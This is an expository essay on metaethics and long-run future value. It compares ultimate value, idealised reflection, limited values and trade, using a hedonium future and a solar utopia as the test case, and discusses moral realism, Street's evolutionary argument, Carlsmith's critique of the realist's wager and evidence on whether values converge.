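# Four ways of valuing the long-run future: ultimate value, idealised reflection, one's own limited values, and trade between values

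## The question and the four answers

Writers on the long-run future compare outcomes that differ in how many beings exist, what kind of beings they are and how long they last. Calling one of these futures better than another requires a standard of value. Four standards recur in the literature: what is truly good whatever anyone thinks, what people would want after ideal reflection, what a person already cares about, and the compromise that those with different values would reach by trade.

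### Two futures

Suppose that humanity can end up in one of two ways.

In the solar future, a hundred billion people live around the Sun and leave the rest of the universe alone. They are happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, science continues, and the Earth is a natural paradise. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) calls a society much like this one a common-sense utopia.

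In the hedonium future, machines have converted every galaxy within reach into hedonium. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, uses this word for matter arranged in the best possible way to generate pleasure. Computers run digital minds in a state of euphoria, and nothing else happens. No humans remain, because simulating a human brain is not the most efficient way to make pleasure. The research organisation Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* puts the number of galaxies that humanity could ever affect at 20 billion, so the hedonium future is vastly larger than the solar one.

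Two people can agree on every fact about these futures and still disagree about which is better. One judges them by whether people lead lives they would choose, the other by how much pleasure there is. How we rank ordinary objects can also depend on a purpose. A good knife is good for cutting, but somebody who wanted a paperweight might rank knives differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), the philosopher Paul Ziff held that all claims about goodness are relative to an end or purpose. On his theory, "the solar future is better" is neither true nor false until somebody, or the context, supplies the end.

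Critics of Ziff's theory reply that moral philosophers plainly use "good" in a sense that is not relative to anything. J. L. Mackie agreed that they do, but concluded that they are mistaken. Even if Ziff is wrong, the comparison cannot start until somebody says what is truly good, because "whatever is truly good" does not by itself rank any futures.

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a future will hold almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. An imagined critic calls this provincial because a galaxy full of agents nothing like humans could find great value in goals of their own. Yudkowsky judges the future by human values, while the critic judges it by the values of whoever lives there.

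### Basic terms

Moral realism, as MacAskill defines it, is the view that facts about value are true independently of what anyone thinks, as facts about a mountain's height are. Moral antirealism is the view that there are no such facts. One antirealist position is subjectivism. Its simplest form, given in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, is that one outcome is morally better than another if and only if you prefer it, much as coriander is delicious only to people who like it. (Academic philosophers often class subjectivism as a weak kind of realism.) An antirealist can care as much as anyone about how the future goes.

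Money is good because it buys things, and many of those things are good only because they lead to others. The chain has to end in something good apart from what it leads to. Philosophers call that kind of value intrinsic and the value of money instrumental. They also distinguish what is good *for* someone, as sleep is good for the sleeper, from what is good without qualification. The hedonium future would be very bad for everyone now alive, but that doesn't settle whether it would be worse without qualification. Some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, deny that anything can be good without being good for someone.

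Values also differ in how many resources it takes to satisfy them. A scope-limited value is almost fully satisfied by a small amount of resources, or by resources in one place or time. A family that wants a piano, for example, gains almost nothing from a second one. With a linear value, twice as much is always twice as good. A doctor who values saving lives this way counts two hundred lives saved as twice as good as one hundred, and two billion as twice as good as one billion. Forethought calculates that if the correct standard is linear, an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, assuming that the other galaxies would otherwise go to no especially good use. Linear values need not be generous. Somebody might want to own galaxies as collector's items and consider owning twice as many to be twice as good.

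The last distinction is between two motives for promoting the good. Someone who promotes the good *de dicto* aims at whatever is in fact best, while someone who promotes it *de re* aims at a particular thing they take to be good. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. On learning that something else was better, she would switch to it if her motive were *de dicto*, but carry on helping the poor if it were *de re*.

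### The four answers

By the standard of ultimate value, a future is good to the extent that it contains what is good in itself, regardless of anyone's attitude. Which of the two futures is better depends on what is good in itself, and there is only one correct answer, even if nobody ever finds it. If only pleasure is good in itself, and twice the pleasure is twice as good, the hedonium future is better by a factor of many billions. If bliss counts for almost nothing without knowledge, friendship and autonomy, the solar future is better. But if bliss is worth even a little by itself, 20 billion galaxies of it could still outweigh one solar system of rich human lives.

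Idealised values are what a person would value after a specified idealising process, such as learning more facts, having more time to think and correcting errors. By this standard, one future is better than another if the person would prefer it at the end of the process. MacAskill suggests that antirealists can speak of the preferences they would have after ideal reflection where realists speak of the correct moral view. For example, a woman might recoil from hedonium today but decide, after centuries of study, that her attachment to human life was mere habit. The hedonium future is then better by her idealised values. Her brother might study for just as long and still think a universe without friendship is a waste. The solar future is then better by his idealised values, though neither of them need have made a mistake.

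A person may also judge these futures only by what she already cares about. Many of her concerns are limited in scope, such as her children, her friends, the survival of her language, and the woods near her house. The solar future gives her nearly all of what she wants and the hedonium future destroys it, so she strongly prefers the solar future, regardless of the number of galaxies. But she has little reason to mind what happens in places that nobody she loves will ever see. A third future, with the solar society at home and hedonium everywhere else, would suit her about as well as the solar future alone. She can therefore offer the distant galaxies in a bargain.

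The standard of trade starts from that observation. Forethought describes an arrangement in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, take all the other accessible galaxies. Each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own values. By the standard of trade, this arrangement is better than both the solar future and the hedonium future, and those two alone are a bad set of options. If those two really were the only possibilities, the groups would have nothing to exchange and could reach a verdict only by agreeing on how much weight each side's values should carry.

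### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about these standards often mix up an evaluative question (what makes a future good?), a predictive question (what will people come to want?) and a practical question (what should a person aim at now?). For food, the equivalent questions would be which diet is healthiest, what people will be eating in fifty years, and what to cook tonight.

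Bostrom's discussion of hedonium in *Superintelligence* separates the evaluative question from the practical one. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that an action is right only if no other would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. That assumption favours converting everything into hedonium, but he is inclined to keep the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and animals and convert only the rest. By his figures, this would leave about one galaxy in a hundred billion unconverted, and he thinks the choice is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

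In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014) objects that the choice affects nothing outside the Milky Way, so only what happens inside it can count. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings there in place of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He suggests that talk of fractions may be as misguided as justifying a murder by pointing to the seven billion people still alive. Haggstrom is right, given the morality that Bostrom has assumed. On a linear view, each region of space adds its value independently of the others, so value elsewhere does not make the loss in the Milky Way any smaller. But Haggstrom also says that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and does not know what he would do, so both men can feel drawn to choose a future that they rank lower.

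MacAskill also allows that the more valuable option may not be the one a person ought to choose. Someone may think a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is more valuable than a guaranteed pleasant future, and still think it wrong to take that risk on behalf of other people. Classical consequentialists, by definition, cannot hold both views, since they believe a person ought always to do whatever would make things go best. Other moral theories allow both.

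Ultimate value is an answer to the evaluative question. It doesn't predict what people will want, because they could learn what is truly good and not care. It also gives an aim only to someone who already wants to promote the good de dicto, that is, whatever the good turns out to be. Idealised values are another answer to the evaluative question, one that an antirealist can accept. They don't predict what people will want either, because what a woman would want after centuries of ideal study may be nothing like what she will want after forty years of ordinary life.

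One's own limited values answer the practical question. A person can pursue them without claiming that they are what makes a future good, much as a parent can put her own child first without thinking the child more important than others. Trade also begins as practical advice, but it relies on an answer to the predictive question, because the terms of a bargain depend on what the parties turn out to want and how much each controls. Treating the bargain as the measure of a good future requires a separate argument.

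### Why the standard matters more as resources grow

At present people seldom need to settle any of this. Forethought observes that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, partly because these goods help people get other things they value. A hedonist, who thinks wellbeing is pleasant experience, doesn't regard health as good in itself but wants to cure a sick man because illness hurts. Someone who thinks wellbeing is getting what one wants also values health only as a means, and would cure the man because illness stops him from doing what he wants.

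That agreement lasts only as long as there are illnesses to cure. Forethought imagines two moral views, each with a list of improvements in order of priority. Both lists start with easily curable diseases, followed by extreme poverty. Far enough down, the lists have nothing in common, and the best future on one rules out the best future on the other. For example, a life optimised for pleasure may drift towards undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, while a being designed to have all its preferences satisfied might feel very little. Nobody can get far in either direction with today's means, so hedonists and preference theorists can still fund the same hospitals.

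Research on happiness already offers a mild example of this. Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), a blog post, reports that Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries come first on positive emotion, and African countries come first on meaning. Everyone can agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but whether it is happier than Finland depends on which measure a person has in mind. People may not have noticed that they were using different ones.

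The post's explanation is that people learn words like "happy" and "good" from ordinary cases, which fit several definitions equally well. Two measures can correlate strongly and still have different winners at the extreme. For example, the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arm. The post argues that moral views diverge more sharply than this. The person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, whereas a religious believer would consider a universe of euphoric nervous tissue an abomination, nowhere near second best. The post instead compares morality to the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, which share one track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the map.

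This problem seems to affect moral realists as well as subjectivists. Slate Star Codex holds that only subjectivists face it, because someone who believes in moral facts can simply do what is right. But a realist still has to find out what is right, and much of the evidence consists of intuitions about ordinary cases, where the rival theories agree.

Forethought points out that, on a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly more valuable than a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star. But accepting that gamble would make no sense for somebody who cares about her children and the woods near her house.

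Growth makes the verdicts differ more, but it also shrinks the share of resources needed to satisfy scope-limited values. One solar system is everything to a civilisation that has only one, but a negligible share of the resources of a civilisation with 20 billion galaxies. The larger civilisation can therefore give people with modest wants nearly all they ask for while giving up very little. Growth helps much less when two groups have different linear values, because each group has a use for every galaxy.

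## Ultimate value: judging the future by what is truly good

By the standard of ultimate value, everyone who ever lives could prefer the solar future to the hedonium future, after as much thought as they like, and still be mistaken.

This standard needs a strong form of moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* defines realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, which a subjectivist could accept. The philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) uses a stricter definition that fits the standard better, on which at least some truths about value are independent even of what we would want or judge after reflection. Hitler's depravity depends on his values, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But realists in Street's sense think that,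 given the values he did have, he was depraved regardless of what anyone, including Hitler, thinks about it.

### Three kinds of realist

Realists disagree about what sort of fact a fact about value is, and therefore about how anyone could find out which future is better.

Non-naturalists think these facts are basic and can't be reduced to facts of physics, biology or psychology. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, counts Russ Shafer-Landau and T. M. Scanlon among them. As Street describes the view, such facts cause nothing, so no experiment could detect them. A non-naturalist who wants to know whether hedonium is better than human life has to think about it, much as a mathematician thinks about numbers. In practice, she uses a method called reflective equilibrium, in which she compares general principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises whichever she trusts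 less until they fit together.

Naturalists think that facts about value are natural facts, in the way that water is H₂O. Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, illustrates this with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, the same man with complete knowledge of his body, psychology and circumstances, who would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his body and situation that Lonnie-Plus would rely on, and those facts hold whether or not anybody thinks about them. Railton extends this account to morality by counting everyone's interests equally. He holds that the morally right thing is what it would be rational to approve, with full information, from the point of view of everyone affected.

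If Railton is right, people can learn about the good by trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he happens to buy 7-Up and feels better, and after a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill, perhaps without knowing why. Societies can also learn this way, but more roughly. A society that discounts the interests of some group is prone to alienation and unrest, even if all its members believe it is just, and the unrest creates pressure to take those interests into account. Railton doesn't claim that this process is reliable, and New World plantation slavery, for example, arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

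He also notes that future generations cannot mobilise on their own behalf. This is a serious gap for the long-run future, because nobody can report from experience what a galaxy of hedonium is like, and the people who would lose most from a bad choice do not yet exist to protest against it.

Richard Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, compares moral inquiry to science. Scientists use their theories to design better measuring instruments, then use those instruments to improve the theories. Boyd argues that this would not work unless the theories were already roughly true. People also test new moral beliefs against the ones they already hold, and he thinks this process, combined with ordinary factual reasoning, can get closer to the truth in the same way. On his view, we would find out whether hedonium is good by continuing to improve moral theory along with psychology and the rest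 of our knowledge.

Other realists start from experience. They say that pain is bad by its very nature, and that anyone who has burned a hand knows it. If we can tell that an experience is good by having it, a mind that had felt the euphoria of hedonium would know that it was good, and the rest of us could rely on its testimony. But an experience can reveal only its own goodness. Feeling bliss wouldn't teach anyone whether friendship is also good. It also wouldn't teach them whether a billion blissful minds are a billion times better than one, because no single mind has all billion experiences.

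Street doubts that even the badness of pain is independent of our attitudes. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report feeling the same sensation as before but say it no longer bothers them. Suppose another drug made a patient enjoy it. If the sensation still counts as pain, it is hard to believe that he is making a mistake by enjoying it. If it no longer counts as pain, then minding a sensation is part of what makes it pain, and its badness depends on an attitude after all. A realist can reply that she meant only independence from beliefs and judgements, and that a felt dislike is neither. This reply is reasonable and leaves the standard largely intact, because the value of a universe of euphoria would still not depend on what anybody thought about it.

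### The case for the standard

Many past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. If their members had judged the long-run future by their own values, they might have been content with slave plantations on every habitable planet. Most people today would say that such a future is actually bad, not just that they dislike it. Railton observes that many tribal peoples have had a single word for both their tribe and humanity, and that moral concern has since widened, with many reversals, to include the whole species. People who failed to see the moral claims of outsiders usually couldn't tell that they were missing something, and we may be missing something else in the same way.

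Moral inquiry also seems to aim at something that people can get wrong. Someone who used to defend slavery and now condemns it thinks she has corrected an error, unlike someone who has stopped liking coriander. People look for moral arguments, worry that they have missed something and change their minds reluctantly, which would be odd if moral views could not be mistaken.

Both points count against using present opinion as the standard, but they don't establish realism. Street describes an antirealist view on which a person's reasons depend on what he would judge in reflective equilibrium. On that view, a slaveholder's present view can be badly wrong, because he would condemn slavery if he thought it through. Idealised values therefore explain past moral blindness about as well as realism does.

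Realists and antirealists can disagree about a slaveholder who knows every relevant fact, makes no error of reasoning and still sees nothing wrong with owning people. Realists say he is mistaken. An antirealist who thinks the slaveholder's reasons depend on his own reflection has to say he isn't, although she can oppose him as fiercely as anyone. People who feel sure he is mistaken have a reason to want ultimate value as their standard. But their feeling is weak evidence that the standard exists, since people who had merely learned to hate slavery would probably feel the same.

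### Mackie's argument from queerness

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would be very strange. If a future were objectively good, anyone who grasped this would have a reason to bring it about, whatever they wanted. No other fact we know of gives people a reason like that. We would also need a special faculty to perceive such facts, unlike sight or ordinary reasoning. Mackie concluded that there are no objective values.

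Railton agrees that moral facts would be intolerably odd if they were an entirely separate kind of fact that acted on us as causes, but he thinks morality doesn't need such facts. He borrows David Hume's character Knave, who cheats whenever it benefits him. Knave can admit that his attitude is unjust and ask why he should care, without misunderstanding what justice is. Railton compares this to logic. A man whose only contradictory beliefs are about two half-forgotten acquaintances may have no reason to look for the contradiction, but those beliefs still can't all be true. Similarly, one act can be morally better than another even if a person's aims give him no reason to do it.

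This reply works especially well for a standard of value, which must rank futures but need not give everyone a reason to pursue the best one. The reply's weak point is that someone can accept all of Railton's facts about human interests and still ask whether satisfying those interests is good. Railton concedes that no definition can close that question. He asks people to judge his definitions by whether they are clear and help explain what happens in the world.

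Non-naturalists need another answer, because they do believe in facts of a separate kind. They can point out that mathematical truths cause nothing either, and few people think mathematics is a mistake. Scanlon holds that each domain has its own standards of truth, so claims about reasons can be true without adding mysterious objects to the world. McPherson, in *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, objects that Scanlon still has to explain why one set of norms is correct and its rivals are not. The comparison with mathematics doesn't help with this, because geometers can study Euclidean and non-Euclidean spaces side by side, whereas a realist who compares the solar and hedonium futures needs one ranking to be the right one.

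### Street's evolutionary argument

Street begins with the claim that evolution shaped our values. Human beings widely believe that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who help them. Creatures with these tendencies left more descendants than creatures without them. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that killing another male's offspring was called for. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only because it was useful to the community. Street admits that the details are speculative and that her argument depends on the biology being right.

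She then asks realists whether natural selection had anything to do with the truth about value. If it didn't, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Careful reflection can't correct the course, because we reflect on a value by testing it against other values, and natural selection shaped those too.

Street argues that ancestors who felt they should care for their children did so, and therefore had more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was correct. She finds this biological explanation simpler than the realist alternative, that natural selection led us towards the truth because ancestors who could recognise what was truly worth doing had an advantage. Her explanation also covers tendencies that many of us now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of our own group, which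 a realist can't explain as recognition of the truth.

Naturalists might answer that our ancestors were good at noticing natural facts, and that facts about value are among them. But Street points out that we use the same evolved judgements to work out which natural facts those are. Others might answer that moral insight is a by-product of general intelligence, like our ability to do astrophysics. Street thinks that such a specialised ability could no more arise by accident than the human eye could.

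Several philosophers have defended realism against Street. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a link between moral attitudes and moral facts all fail. A Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out a common response: if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief, and it is hard to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* defends Street against a related objection, which it attributes to Katia Vavova, that arguments like Street's work only if they lead to scepticism about everything. Scanlon's realism may avoid the problem because it doesn't require natural selection to have tracked the truth. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that Scanlon's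 view escapes the dilemma as Street states it but faces another version.

The objection about reasons for belief suggests that something is wrong with Street's argument, but it doesn't explain how we came to know about value. Even a successful explanation might not help us judge the long-run future. Natural selection could have trained our ancestors' judgement about children, allies and enemies, but they never had to choose between one solar system of people and 20 billion galaxies of euphoria. Any ability we have to compare those futures must extend a more ordinary ability, as astrophysics extends our understanding of thrown stones. Astronomers can check their extensions with telescopes, but we have no comparable instrument for checking judgements about value.

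Street's argument does not apply to Railton's account of a person's good, because she classes it as antirealist. Suppose that Ann, if fully informed, would want herself to want a long life. A long life is then part of her good, but it would stop being so if her attitudes changed enough. Evolution can shape what is good for Ann by shaping Ann, so there is no coincidence to explain. But engineers could also change what is good for people by changing what those people want. A civilisation could bring its inhabitants' good closer to hedonium by first changing the inhabitants, and Ann's descendants would then have no grounds for complaint.

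### If the truth is alien or repellent

Many people would be repelled if the truth about what is good favoured hedonium, and the truth could be stranger than that. In *Against the normative realist's wager*, Joe Carlsmith considers the possibility that the correct norms require us to be indifferent to everything, including innocent people burning alive. He is somewhat tempted to call this a bad objective order and rebel against it.

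A realist can say that our revulsion is mistaken. Street's insect-like people, who value individuals only for their use to the community, might be just as disgusted by a solar society devoted to personal freedom. If there is a truth here, one side is wrong, and the strength of our disgust doesn't show which.

But a realist who relies on reflective equilibrium can't dismiss disgust altogether, because reactions to cases make up much of her evidence. A theory on which nearly everything we care about is worthless conflicts with most of that evidence, so we would need very good grounds to believe it. The true good could still be utterly alien to us, but we would be unlikely ever to have grounds for thinking so, which is a problem for anyone who wants to aim at it.

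Railton limits how alien the good can be by tying it to human beings. He says values can be "objective without being cosmic". On his view, they exist only because humans do, and they depend on what matters to us and how we live. He still allows that some people might need unappetising things to flourish, and warns against wishful thinking about this.

Someone can also accept the ranking but refuse to act on it, as Bostrom does when he would preserve the Milky Way rather than converting it into hedonium.

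### The realist's wager

Somebody who finds these objections convincing might still decide to act as if realism were true. If it is false, she reasons, nothing matters, so she can't lose anything by ignoring that possibility. Carlsmith calls this the realist's wager and sets it out with three possibilities. Either there are non-natural facts about value, or things matter even though the natural world is all there is, or nihilism is true and there are no facts about what matters. Write R, M and N for her credences in these three, meaning the probabilities that she gives them. The expected importance of an outcome is then

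R × (its importance if there are non-natural facts) + M × (its importance if things matter in a purely natural world) + N × 0.

Suppose that R is 1%, M is zero and N is 99%. Nihilism contributes nothing, so only the first term is left, and she should choose exactly as she would if she were certain of realism.

The wager could determine which future she works for. Perhaps she thinks that if there are non-natural facts about value, total utilitarianism is correct, and that if there are none, she cares about her children and the woods near her house. By the wager, a 1% credence in such facts is enough for her to side with hedonium. According to Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, Yudkowsky held a version of this reasoning in 1997. Carlsmith adds that it led Yudkowsky to want the singularity, a takeoff in machine intelligence, to come as fast as possible,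 which Yudkowsky later considered extremely misguided.

Carlsmith tests the wager with an imaginary angel called Martha, who knows whether realism is true and offers a deal. If realism is true, she will give you a hundred dollars. If it isn't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. With the credences above, the deal has an expected value of one dollar, from the 1% chance of getting a hundred. The 99% chance of the burning doesn't lower that value, because the burning happens only if nothing matters. The wagerer should therefore accept the deal, and Carlsmith thinks this is reason enough to reject the wager.

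One problem is that the wagerer gives zero probability to joy, grief and pain mattering in a purely natural world. Few people can be certain that they would not. If she moves one percentage point from nihilism to that possibility, she faces a 1% chance of a hundred dollars that matter against a 1% chance of more than a hundred horrible deaths that matter. The deal is then terrible, even though she still thinks nihilism is 98% likely.

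A more moderate wagerer might give a 10% chance to there being non-natural facts, a 1% chance to things mattering in a purely natural world, and an 89% chance to nihilism. Martha offers her two buttons. The red one saves one life if there are non-natural facts, and the blue one saves a number of lives if there aren't. By the formula, red is worth a tenth of a life and blue is worth a hundredth of a life for each life it would save, so the two are equal when blue saves ten. The wagerer should therefore prefer a 10% chance of saving one person to a 90% chance of saving nine. Carlsmith would press blue even if it gave only a 50% chance of saving one person.

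The wagerer might say that everything matters more if realism is true, perhaps ten times more. Then she should prefer a 10% chance of saving one person to a 90% chance of saving ninety-nine. Carlsmith finds such an adjustment somewhat appealing, but sees no obvious place to stop adjusting. The commands of a living God might matter more than abstract facts about value, and someone could invent a monster whose commands matter even more. Reducing Suffering makes a similar objection with an all-good square circle that rewards prayer. Anyone who lets enormous stakes outweigh tiny probabilities can construct a wager for almost any absurd idea.

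Carlsmith's deeper objection applies even to someone who is sure that the only alternative to realism is nihilism. If nihilism is true, there is nothing we should do, so it isn't true that we should be indifferent to burning children. A nihilist can still care about the children and try to save them. Carlsmith compares her to a tribe that has stopped believing in the god Galumph but still loves its temples. Of two other tribes, one believes that Galumph lives in its temples and the other that its temples are Galumph. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to the believers' temples and burn a thousand of the unbelievers' temples. If the tribes consider only what is good for Galumph, the offer looks like a gain for two tribes and a loss for none, but the unbelievers never agreed to decide that way.

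The wagerer can reply that the nihilist's love is just an unjustified attitude, and that decisions should rest on what there is reason to do. She might add that without realism she could not work out what matters. But people can decide by asking what they want, or what they would want if they knew more, and most people who stopped believing in realism would not become indifferent to fire. For the few who would become completely indifferent, Carlsmith grants that the wager is better than giving up.

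### When the standard can be defended

None of this shows realism is false. But without the wager, a realist can't use a 1% credence to justify ignoring the other possibilities. How much weight a modest credence deserves is a separate problem.

A defender of ultimate value has to believe that even ideal reflection could end in error. If the good is simply whatever people would want after ideal reflection, ultimate value ranks futures exactly as idealised values do and adds nothing. The defender also has to explain how we could know what is good, and why that knowledge extends to futures unlike anything our ancestors faced. A non-naturalist must also say what makes one ranking correct and its rivals wrong. A naturalist has to find natural facts that make things good even when people's desires change, which Railton's account of a person's good does not provide. Realists who start from pleasure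 and pain have the simplest explanation of how we know about value, but they still have to show how the goodness of many experiences adds up, or that nothing else is good.

The standard can guide a realist's choices only if she also wants to promote the good de dicto, meaning whatever is in fact good, even if it turns out to be something she now finds repellent. Until she knows what it is, she may do best to avoid irreversible decisions. Carlsmith thinks that, on many views of ethics, it is reasonable to aim for a wise and capable future whose inhabitants can investigate these questions better than we can. The realist has a particular reason to share that aim, because either converting the galaxies too early or swearing never to touch them could be an enormous mistake.

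## Would people converge on the truth about value?

A realist can count on a wise and capable future to go well only if its inhabitants will find out what is good and then bring it about. The standard of ultimate value doesn't guarantee that they will do either. A realist can consistently believe that hedonium is the best use of the galaxies, but that nobody will ever discover this, or that everyone will discover it and build the solar future anyway. A realist who expects the future to go well unaided therefore needs a further claim about what people will come to believe and want.

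Forethought argues that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. People could still reach that range if something guided them towards it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim at flight. Wings evolved more than once without anyone aiming for them, because flying helped animals reproduce. An optimistic realist has to identify something that would steer people towards the good as reliably as engineering and natural selection led to flight.

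People might produce good things as by-products of pursuing other aims. Whatever they want, they will probably acquire knowledge and satisfy many preferences, and these may be good in themselves. Forethought doubts that this would be enough, because people make less of a thing when they value it only as a means. If Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob buys books only to become well read, Alice will end up with far more. Self-interest has a similar limit. It has made the world rich because both sides gain from trade, but it gives nobody a reason to create happy strangers, and it could give people a reason to create miserable servants. Realists must therefore hope mainly that people will come to aim at the good.

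### Widespread, accurate and motivational

Forethought calls what she needs "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". It happens if, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power come to understand accurately what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. Each adjective rules out a different failure, which is easiest to see if we assume that hedonium is best.

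Convergence counts as widespread if it includes most of the people who hold power, even if they are few. If one philosopher in a thousand recognises the value of hedonium and the other 999 control the galaxies, her insight changes little unless she can bargain with them. If a single dictator controlled everything, only the dictator would have to see the truth and care about it. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought, for this reason, that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of ending well.

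Accuracy means that people converge on the right view. If they all settled on the solar future instead, their agreement would be a disaster by the standard of ultimate value.

Convergence is motivational if people act on what they have learned. A whole civilisation could accept that hedonium is best and still make no effort to produce it. Forethought has in mind the motive of promoting the good de dicto, that is, promoting whatever turns out to be good. Some philosophers find this motive fetishistic, and it can sound colder than caring about particular people. Forethought replies that if the target is narrow, people would hit it only by coincidence unless some of them were trying to. People need not start out with the motive, since on strong forms of realism they might acquire it by reflecting.

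"Reasonably good conditions" means that nothing prevents people from producing a near-best future once they want to. Extinction could prevent this, as could an early generation's decisions that later ones can't reverse. Competition might produce a future that nobody chose, even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. False ideas might spread so well, and discourage doubt so strongly, that people who adopted them could never give them up. Forethought treats these as separate risks and mainly asks whether people would converge even if they avoided all of them.

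### Evidence from surveys and history

People already agree on a good deal, and some of their apparent moral disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. But some of the agreement is a result of pressure. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pressed the Church to give it up. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against plural marriage. Mormons at first conformed only outwardly, but today most sincerely disapprove of the practice. Federal pressure is enough to explain this change, whether or not polygamy is wrong.

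Forethought also points out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two friends who set out from the same spot will still be close together after each has walked ten metres, but they may not be after a hundred miles. Forethought suggests modelling each person's reflection as a random walk on a plane. The expected distance between two walkers then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. However, this model assumes that people wander in no particular direction. A realist may think that good arguments pull people towards the truth, in which case walkers who start far apart could finish together. Both views are consistent with people's values being fairly close today.

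According to Forethought's summary of the World Values Survey, an international series of opinion surveys, societies that industrialise and then turn to knowledge work tend to shift from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values and from "survival" to "self-expression" values. Roughly, people become less deferential to religion and authority and care more about personal freedom. Democracy has also become so respectable that most non-democracies pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

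Values may still be moving apart overall. Forethought cites *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), in which Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world had grown over about forty years. It grew especially in "emancipative values", which cover attitudes to homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, suicide, prostitution, abortion and obedience in children. Support for these values rose in Oceania, Europe and the Americas, but held steady or fell in Africa and Asia. Forethought has not vetted the study and warns that any such result depends on which values researchers choose and how they weight them. If the finding is right, it counts against the view that prosperity alone makes people liberal, because much of Asia grew rapidly richer over the same period.

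Neither set of results is much evidence about the far future. People can agree completely about divorce and still disagree about whether to fill a galaxy with euphoric digital minds, a question most of them have no view on. Continuing disagreement about divorce wouldn't refute the optimistic realist either, because her claim is about what people would believe after far more thought, under better conditions.

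Surveys also can't show that a trend is heading towards the truth. Modern people judge the past by modern values, so they would see history as improving even if it weren't heading towards the truth. Forethought illustrates this with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand along a beach at sunset and each sees the line of reflected light pointing straight at himself.

There are several ordinary explanations for the spread of liberal values. It may have been luck, and a German victory in the Second World War might have made today's values much more authoritarian. Liberal societies may do better in industrial economies, but that advantage could disappear once machines do all the work. Or countries may have conformed to one another to trade and avoid war. If any one of these fully explains the spread, there is no reason to expect moral progress to continue indefinitely.

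How much progress there has been also depends on the values used to judge it. A total utilitarian might regret that families have become smaller. Forethought calculates that the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. She would also be appalled by factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. She may still think the abolition of slavery was an enormous improvement, but she will not see steady progress overall.

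### Does the spread of liberalism support realism?

The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that the spread of liberalism is evidence for moral realism. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, describes Huemer's argument and the debate that followed. Huemer uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He thinks it has spread too quickly for biological evolution to explain, and that a purely cultural explanation would need a series of large coincidences, because so many different cultures have moved the same way. He thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually recognised that liberalism is objectively true.

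Nathan Cofnas replied in 2020 that no coincidences are needed. In his account, alpha males dominated early human groups, as they do chimpanzee groups. Several hundred thousand years ago, hunter-gatherers overthrew these males and established equality, at least among adult men. Agriculture brought hierarchy back, because hierarchical and warlike societies destroyed or absorbed the more equal ones. But most people in a hierarchy dislike being abused, so they resisted and demanded better treatment. As societies grew richer and less violent, people found it easier to empathise with one another, which made them more liberal still.

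Self-interest and empathy would have had these effects whether or not liberalism was true. Cofnas argues that if realists and antirealists both expect liberalism to spread, its spread can't be evidence for either view. He doesn't claim to have refuted realism.

Arvan accepts this reply as far as non-naturalists are concerned. They could say people adopted liberalism both because it was true and because it was in their interest. But if self-interest and empathy are enough to explain what happened, non-naturalists need some other reason to believe the truth contributed.

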